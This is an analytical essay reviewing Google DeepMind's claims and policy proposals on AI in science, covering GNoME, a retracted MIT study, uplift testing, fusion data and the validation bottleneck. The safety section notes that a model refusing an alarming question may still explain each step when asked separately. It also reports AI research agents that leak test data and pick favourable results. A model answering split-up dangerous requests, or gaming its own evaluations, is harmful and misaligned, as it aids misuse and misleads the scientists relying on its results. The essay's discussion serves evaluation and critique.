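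Exaggerated claims about discoveries are harder to catch. The essay's example from materials science is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which looked stable in simulations at low temperature. Two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a random sample of the 380,000, as 404 Media reported. In April 2024 they concluded that there was scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their main chemical objection, quoted in The Stack, was that many entries assume a regular arrangement of metal ions that would be unlikely in reality.

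The objection makes sense in terms of a crystal's free energy, F = E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, a measure of disorder. The arrangement with the lowest F is the stable one. Near absolute zero, the TS term almost vanishes, so an ordered arrangement of two metals may have the lowest F. At furnace temperatures, a random mixture of the same metals may have a lower F. In that case, the simulation lists a new compound, but a chemist would find a disordered and perhaps familiar material.

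Griffin and colleagues fairly called the 380,000 crystals "candidates for new materials", but did not mention the criticism, which was by then seven months old. In 2026 Kohli repeated an estimate that GNoME had delivered the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress, while acknowledging that laboratories still had to make and test the most promising materials. That estimate counts predictions as discoveries, when GNoME is better described as a long list of candidates, some of them poor.

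The essay contains a plainer mistake involving a study from the same field. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomised waves. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials. The Decoder listed the other headline results as 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

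On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the study's data or in the truth of its findings. Griffin and colleagues removed their reference to the study that month. In a note on the essay, they admitted that they had missed the warning signs and called the episode a "good reminder to be appropriately skeptical with big claims!" A PDF copy of the essay still links to the study twice.

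They deserve credit for the open correction, and their argument does not depend on the study. But a randomised comparison of working scientists with and without AI would have been unusually strong evidence that AI speeds up discovery, and they had nothing similar to replace it. They had also cited the study in the month it appeared as a preprint, before any journal had reviewed it.

### Understanding

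A model may predict how a protein folds without helping anyone understand why. In a *Nature* survey, scientists named reliance on pattern matching without such understanding as the biggest risk of AI in research. Griffin and colleagues reply that some systems produce results people can read, such as computer code, and that researchers can extract ideas from other systems. For example, one team identified unfamiliar chess strategies in AlphaZero and taught them to human experts. Predictions can also lead to new research. Biologists used AlphaFold to search for proteins by shape and found an ancient relative of the gene-editing protein Cas13. The discovery changed their view of how that protein family evolved.

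Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, raise the subtler problem that scientists may believe they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions. Scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for an explanation. Researchers in a field may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And they may treat AI as neutral although it reflects the views of its developers and the biases in its training data.

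The essay's examples show that AI can lead to understanding, but not that scientists will notice when it hasn't. In the Cas13 case, biologists went on to study what they had found, but a busy laboratory might stop at the prediction. Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual, however, and they do not measure how often this happens. The problem also predates AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually overestimate their understanding, and that any mathematical model that predicts well tends to make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on their article, adds that scientists who hand their thinking to language models take on illusions they could have avoided. A sensible precaution is to ask scientists to predict, without the model, what would happen if conditions changed.

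### Equity and the environment

Science already neglects many people. For example, genetic studies rely heavily on data from people of European ancestry, and a model trained on such data may have the same gap. Griffin and colleagues hope that free databases will help poorer laboratories, but accept that databases cannot replace long-term investment in people and equipment. Aiken and colleagues warn that unequal access to AI could concentrate influence among researchers who already have resources.

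On the environment, the authors cite a 2021 estimate that large data centres produced 0.1–0.2% of global emissions. They expect the emissions saved by better batteries, power grids and computer chips to far outweigh AI's own emissions. This is the weakest of their five replies, because the estimate predates the boom in language models and most of the savings had not yet been achieved.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

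Safety is the ninth ingredient in the production function. Griffin and colleagues note that frameworks for classifying AI risks rarely consider benefits in the same area, a criticism that also applies to the 2021 taxonomy Griffin co-wrote. They want project teams to assess both risks and benefits, and to ask how likely each effect is, when it would occur and how much AI would add to it.

Many safety tests start with a list of content that a model must not produce, then measure how often it complies. The authors think this works for some risks, such as inaccurate answers, but poorly for biosecurity. The same facts about a virus may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Lists also tend to cover what has caused harm before, such as viruses from past outbreaks, and so miss new threats.

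They suggest that it may be better to test what a model can do, or how much it helps people to do something dangerous. The second measure is called uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose that 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 12 of 100 similar novices complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is 8 percentage points. Measuring uplift is more informative than counting refusals, because a model may refuse an alarming question but still explain every step when a user asks about the steps separately.

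Uplift tests have drawbacks too. They are slow, they usually need a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and a result for one model may not apply to the next. The result also doesn't show whether the ability is a danger or a benefit, which Griffin and colleagues say depends on who might misuse the model and who can get access to it. A list of forbidden content is still an easy first filter, so developers have good reason to use it alongside uplift tests.

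### AI's abilities in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the authors judged that AI assistants made "a relatively small contribution to a relatively narrow range of tasks" in science. They wrote that AI still struggled to match the deeper creativity and reasoning of human scientists, and would need further breakthroughs to do so. Those breakthroughs came within two years in mathematics.

Their best evidence at the time was the four Olympiad problems. In 2025 a Gemini model solved five of six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. Kohli's team also tried another system, AlphaEvolve, on more than fifty open problems, and it improved on the best known solution in 20% of them. In a later study with the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, AlphaEvolve found a new construction for the finite-field Kakeya problem. The problem is to find how few points a set can have if it contains a line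 in every direction, in a space with finitely many points.

Kohli also reports that his team and outside mathematicians used AI to make significant progress on partial differential equations. He describes this as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In early 2026 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before AI solved such a grand challenge.

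The 2024 judgement is therefore out of date for mathematics. In the essay's terms, the new constructions are at least extrapolation. It is less clear whether any of them is invention, because people had posed the questions. The essay's account of AI-shaped problems has held up better. Mathematics fits it, with an endless supply of possible proofs and a nearly perfect measure of success, since a computer can check each step.

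Progress in mathematics is a poor guide to sciences that depend on experiments. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* criticises big companies' "AI scientist" products for concentrating on literature and hypotheses while largely avoiding experimental validation. Griffin and colleagues had also expected automation to be harder where research needs wet laboratories, human participants or long periods of observation. They were too cautious about human participants. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that designed, ran and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 people in about 17 hours of computing time, plus the time to collect data. It did the same for two other studies. But online experiments are among the easiest to automate, and even if an AI system can plan a clinical trial in an afternoon, researchers must still wait for the patients' disease to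 progress.

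## Policy proposals for AI in science

Griffin and colleagues ended their 2024 essay with four proposals for governments and research funders: a public list of problems for AI to solve, a network of bodies to improve scientific data, AI training for every postgraduate science student, and quick research on how scientists use AI. They also wanted governments to act on existing good ideas, such as experimenting with faster ways to award grants.

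### The four proposals

Griffin and colleagues suggested that policymakers, AI laboratories and funders ask scientists for "Hilbert problems" for AI, backed by a major global fund. The name refers to the 23 unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900, which guided much of the next century's mathematics. Anyone who proposed a problem would explain why it matters, why it suits AI, why others may be neglecting it, what data is missing and how to measure progress in the near term. The best ideas could become competitions.

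A list of open problems like Hilbert's could get scattered teams working on the same question. But Hilbert had no money to hand out, and a call with a fund attached would encourage every field to lobby for its own problem. A preference for problems suited to AI would also favour fields that already have plenty of data. The judges would need to give substantial weight to how neglected each problem is.

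On data, Griffin and colleagues proposed an international network of "AI for Science Data Observatories" with long-term funding. Each would run quick stocktakes in which experts map the data a field has, lacks or cannot access. Observatories could also plan new databases, such as one for laboratory results that scientists now throw away, and public funders could require researchers to deposit those results. Griffin and colleagues also wanted governments to make particular organisations accountable for acting on each stocktake, so that it led to more than a report.

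They proposed that governments set a clear goal that every postgraduate science student be able to take an introductory course in AI, as many now do in statistics. More advanced courses would cover problems such as leakage, where test data gets into a model's training data and makes the model look better than it is. This is the easiest of the four proposals to defend, because few researchers feel well enough trained.

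The last proposal concerns metascience, the study of how science works. Economists can take years to find out which research practices succeed. Griffin and colleagues wanted faster answers about who uses AI well, what holds others back, and whether AI is helping or harming creativity and reliability. They also wanted governments to try new kinds of institution, such as Focused Research Organisations, which tackle a single problem too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. It would make sense to start with metascience, because its findings would show which problems, datasets and courses deserve funding.

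### What governments have taken up

Britain has come closest to doing what the essay proposed. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) directs up to £137 million to the field and sets "missions", or ambitious targets with deadlines. The first is to speed up research on new drugs. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, aims by 2030 to store and curate all useful data from every experiment at its own facilities. A government metascience unit has funded 18 early-career researchers to study how AI is changing science and plans a national survey of researchers' use of AI. UKRI lists AI skills among six priorities in its own AI strategy.

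The government's plans match the essay's proposals only loosely. The government chose fields in which Britain is already strong, whereas the essay called for a public competition of ideas backed by a global fund, which does not seem to have been created. UKRI's data plan covers its own facilities, and a priority called "skills" is a weaker commitment than a course for every postgraduate. The metascience work fits best, but Griffin and colleagues had noted in 2024 that governments were already investing in it.

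In the United States, the closest parallel is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to train AI models and agents on government scientific data. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 required the energy secretary to draw up at least 20 science and technology challenges, a national version of the Hilbert list. Another apparent parallel is a White House report of July 2026, *Science: A New Golden Age*. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the report proposes portable fellowships and institutional experiments across a federal research portfolio of about $200 billion. Its title is nearly the same as the essay's, but "golden age" is also one of President Trump's favourite slogans.

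The essay's only certain influence is within Griffin's own company. Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025) openly builds on it and repeats several of its ideas, including public challenges, lists of missing data and training for scientists. Google later produced a version for Australia.

There is evidence that Griffin and his colleagues had contact with people involved in British government policy. Google DeepMind presented the essay at its AI for Science Forum, where the government's chief scientific adviser spoke, according to Digital Science's *Deep minds*. Griffin and his colleagues also thanked Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, for an interview or comments. The 2025 science strategy was meant to help deliver that plan.

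But many people were proposing similar measures. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for bold investment in data, tools and talent for British science, and a US Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress had already proposed AI grand challenges. The British strategy's foreword praises Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for their work on protein folding but does not mention the essay. The essay may have helped make these ideas respectable, but there is no good evidence that any government adopted a measure because of it.

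### The fusion stocktake

Griffin has since tried out only one of the four proposals, the data stocktakes. For the April 2026 essay, Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts on nuclear fusion, which releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. The fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, and the experts mostly discussed reactors that hold the plasma in place with magnets.

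The paper describes four uses for AI. The first is to imitate slow simulations. Scientists run a simulation many times with different inputs, then train a "surrogate" model to predict the outputs. This may greatly shorten calculations that take weeks on a supercomputer, although the surrogate will also copy any errors in the original simulation. Second, AI can help plan experiments and run the reactor, for example by adjusting the magnets as the plasma moves. Third, it can clean up noisy measurements or estimate what a damaged sensor would have read. Fourth, it can speed up work on supporting technology, such as materials for the reactor wall.

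All of this needs data, which the authors sort into three kinds:

- **Experimental data** is plentiful but mostly raw. The well-checked datasets may cover only a few hundred or a few thousand "shots", as physicists call single runs of a reactor. Shots are expensive, so scientists avoid ones that might fail, and much of the data looks alike.
- **Simulation data** is scarce in the form that AI needs. A physicist usually runs a simulation to answer one narrow question, and has little reason to run it thousands more times to train a surrogate.
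- **Dark data** is the knowledge in logbooks and people's heads, such as a note that a strange reading came from a broken part.

Griffin and colleagues trace these problems to three "debts" that built up over decades. The technical debt is old code and poor data systems, because the priority was always to get the machine working. The bureaucratic debt is a tangle of owners and rules. At Culham in Oxfordshire, for instance, the MAST reactor's funder had strong open-data requirements, but the government department that funds its successor, MAST-U, does not have the same policies. The human and cultural debt is a shortage of software engineers and scientists' fear that others will misuse imperfect data or criticise them for releasing it.

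The eight recommendations are meant to be projects that somebody could fund and carry out within a year or two.

| Recommendation | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|
| Add MAST-U data to the open archive for MAST | Conflicting rules and too few data engineers |
| Release at least 30% of the Joint European Torus's experimental data by 2028 | Shared ownership and unchecked data |
| Hold a competition to predict plasma disruptions | Models that have mostly proved themselves on past disruptions |
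| Expand a platform where experts label data with AI's help | Slow labelling by hand |
| Modernise the main simulation codes | Old software that is hard to use for training AI |
| Build well-documented surrogate models | Surrogates that nobody maintains after the paper appears |
| Have experts guide AI agents through a simulation code and record the lessons | Know-how that exists only in experts' heads |
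| Create "Fusion-Bench", a test of how well language models understand fusion | No agreed measure of progress |

The Joint European Torus (JET), also at Culham, ran for 40 years until 2023. One expert called its data a "stranded asset". Euratom, the European Union's nuclear research body, funded JET, a network called EUROfusion managed the science, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) operated the reactor. All of them may have to agree before anyone can release the data, and Griffin and colleagues expect getting that agreement to be much harder than deciding what to release.

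The choice of data also matters. The project could publish only checked data about notable discoveries, or it could include raw data and records of normal operation. Leaving out uneventful shots would be a mistake, because a model that predicts disruptions has to learn what a plasma looks like when no disruption is coming. The essay also doesn't specify whether the 30% refers to shots, measurements or data volume, so a project could meet the target by releasing whatever was easiest.

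A disruption is a sudden loss of control over the plasma in a fusion reactor. Disruptions can end an experiment and damage the reactor, and they are one of the biggest obstacles to a working fusion power plant. AI models already predict disruptions accurately in data from past experiments. Griffin and colleagues propose a competition to predict them in future experiments, so that no team can tune its model to known answers. Organisers might pay for special experiments on MAST-U to test difficult cases. Separate contests would test whether a model still works when sensors fail, whether it works on a different reactor, whether it gives enough warning to act, and whether it helps explain the cause.

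They are right to look beyond accuracy. If 10 of every 100 shots end in a disruption, a model that always predicts a calm shot will be right 90% of the time but useless. The organisers should also count false alarms, which the essay does not mention, because an operator who keeps stopping the reactor for no reason will soon ignore the model.

### Disagreements and the official response

The authors list six debates among the 25 experts but don't record how many people took each side. The one that most complicates the case for the stocktake is whether old data is worth the trouble. Some of the money for JET's archive could instead go towards making future experiments AI-ready. The British strategy generally prefers new data to old, but makes an exception for UKAEA's fusion records because nobody can recreate them. That is a fair argument for saving the records, but it doesn't settle how much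 to spend on cleaning them.

Another debate is whether to tidy and standardise the data at all, or whether engineers should use AI to get reactors working with noisy data and give up on a perfect scientific understanding. The experts also differed over whether to improve proven uses of AI or try bolder ones, such as a general "foundation model" for fusion. Two other debates are whether Britain should rejoin ITER, the international fusion project, and whether it should put more money into alternatives to magnetic confinement, such as lasers. The last is whether the government should charge companies for its data or let everyone have it for free.

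UKAEA published a short, friendly summary. It agreed that making good use of fusion data is important and that progress would require collaboration, but it did not commit to any of the eight recommendations.

The stocktake partly succeeds as a test of the 2024 proposal. It shows that a small team can turn interviews into a list of specific projects, which is more useful than a general complaint about data. But it gives no budgets, and for most projects it names a range of possible leaders without making anyone responsible for acting, though the 2024 essay treated that kind of accountability as essential. Fusion is also an easy case, with only about ten leading facilities worldwide. Griffin and his co-authors acknowledge that fields such as genomics look quite different and would need careful planning.

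### The validation bottleneck

Better data will help AI produce more ideas, which someone then has to test. *Conjecture Machines*, an unsigned essay that Google DeepMind published in July 2026, mainly argues that AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and costly.

The problem is easy to see in a simplified formula:

confirmed discoveries per year = ideas tested per year × share of tested ideas that are right

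Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in 20 is right, so it makes one discovery a year. If an agent gives it 1,000 more ideas of the same quality, it still makes one. If the agent ranks ideas well enough that one in five of those tested is right, the laboratory makes four. Agents can therefore help before anyone builds a new laboratory, but only if they rank ideas well.

Google DeepMind's best-known example concerns Co-Scientist, its agent for generating hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked highest matched the team's unpublished answer that the superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to get into new species.

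Penadés's group had already published part of that answer. Its 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* showed that these pieces of mobile DNA take tails from viruses in order to spread, and *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the team had given this paper to Co-Scientist. The system still had to suggest that tails from different viruses would let the DNA spread to different species, which is a good idea but a much smaller step than the story implies. Google DeepMind does not mention the earlier paper. The comparison between two days and a decade is also unfair, because the team spent much of the decade proving its hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not do.

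In the essay's other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. In laboratory tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Chance alone would put both successful drugs on Co-Scientist's list 3 times in 10.

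The bottleneck is less severe in mathematics because computers can check formal proofs. In subjects that mathematicians have not yet translated into a language such as Lean, an AI system can at least criticise its own work. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, for example, uses one model to write proofs and another to look for flaws. In February 2026, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week.

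A computer can certify that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended and decide whether the result matters. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", where AI produces results faster than people can review them.

Google DeepMind treats computer science as a similar exception, but this is less convincing for experiments that run on a computer. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research. The systems could run their own tests cheaply, but she found that they chose unsuitable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and picked out favourable results afterwards.

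### Four priorities for the age of agents

Google DeepMind proposes four priorities, the first of which is to give all scientists access to the best agents. It wants researchers to choose their own tools without much paperwork, and funders to work out quickly whether laboratories need bigger budgets to pay for them. The price of a given ability is falling, but total spending will probably rise as agents take on longer tasks. Wider access would also let independent scientists test the agents, which may be the best reason for it.

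The second proposal is to make public data easy for agents to use. For low-risk data, this mostly means good documentation and software connections, plus engineers to maintain them. Sensitive data is harder, and the essay suggests building a system for agents modelled on OpenSAFELY, a British system that lets researchers analyse health data securely. The new system would keep a record of what the agents do.

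The third priority, more places to test ideas, follows most directly from the bottleneck. Governments could rent out bench space and machine time at public laboratories, and build automated ones. According to the British strategy, a robotic chemist in Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. But automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and a robot can't make cells grow faster. Britain had already promised a call for proposals on automated laboratories eight months before *Conjecture Machines* appeared.

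The fourth proposal is to help peer reviewers, the scientists who judge papers and grant applications. AI has made polished writing so easy to produce that it now indicates little about a proposal's quality. Google DeepMind suggests that applicants disclose how they used AI and that reviewers use agents too, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which may help, though interviews cost more and can favour established scientists.

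Agents could help reviewers keep up with the number of papers, but *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that peer review assumes a human author whom others can question and punish. An agent has no career to lose, so disclosure rules will work only if a named scientist remains responsible for everything the agent did.

### Who would gain

Google sells AI models and the computing power to run them, so much of this advice would bring it customers. Public money for agents could go directly to Google. Training would teach scientists to use products like Google's, and better data would make those products more useful. Public laboratories would also benefit Google, because AI that generates ideas is more valuable when there is more capacity to test them.

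Griffin and colleagues acknowledged their vantage point in 2024 and the company's own fusion team in 2026. These disclosures give readers reason to be careful, but don't show which proposals to doubt. Readers can better judge each proposal by asking whether it would still make sense if Google got nothing from it.

The proposals for testing facilities, metascience and basic training easily pass this test. Scientists need laboratories to test hypotheses, whether a person or an AI came up with them, and independent research on AI in science could embarrass the companies that sell AI. Open data mostly passes too. JET's data is generally unavailable for commercial use, so releasing it would help Google DeepMind's fusion team, but it would also help universities and rival companies, and the public has already paid for it. It is reasonable to ask whether large companies should help pay to clean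 up the data, a question the fusion essay leaves open.

The proposal on access to agents deserves the most suspicion. Google DeepMind argues that a country's ability to use agents throughout its science may matter more than its ability to train a leading model. This may be true, but Google sells agents and so has an interest in governments believing it. *AI is transforming science*, a February 2026 essay by two senior Google executives (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026), also calls for more researchers to have access to AI tools. It praises the Genesis Mission as a model for public-private partnership without mentioning that Google DeepMind is one of the mission's partners.

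Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, has warned that without urgent action the country could become a "high-value AI customer", as Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*. A country that relies on foreign AI agents for its research could face higher prices or lose access, yet scientists who wait for a domestic alternative may fall behind. Governments can reduce the risk of dependence by buying from several suppliers, keeping control of their data and paying for independent tests before they sign long contracts. Google's framework recommends that researchers be able to move data and software between providers. This is good advice, but it also suits Google, whose cloud business is smaller than Amazon's and Microsoft's.

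In the same framework, Google asks for copyright law to let developers train AI on publicly available material without lengthy negotiations with its owners. The 2024 essay did not ask for this. Griffin and colleagues wanted publicly funded research to be open by default, where possible. Google's proposal would help some scientists search the literature, but it would also settle a commercial dispute in Google's favour, and that dispute reaches far beyond science. Governments can accept the case for open research without accepting Google's position on copyright.
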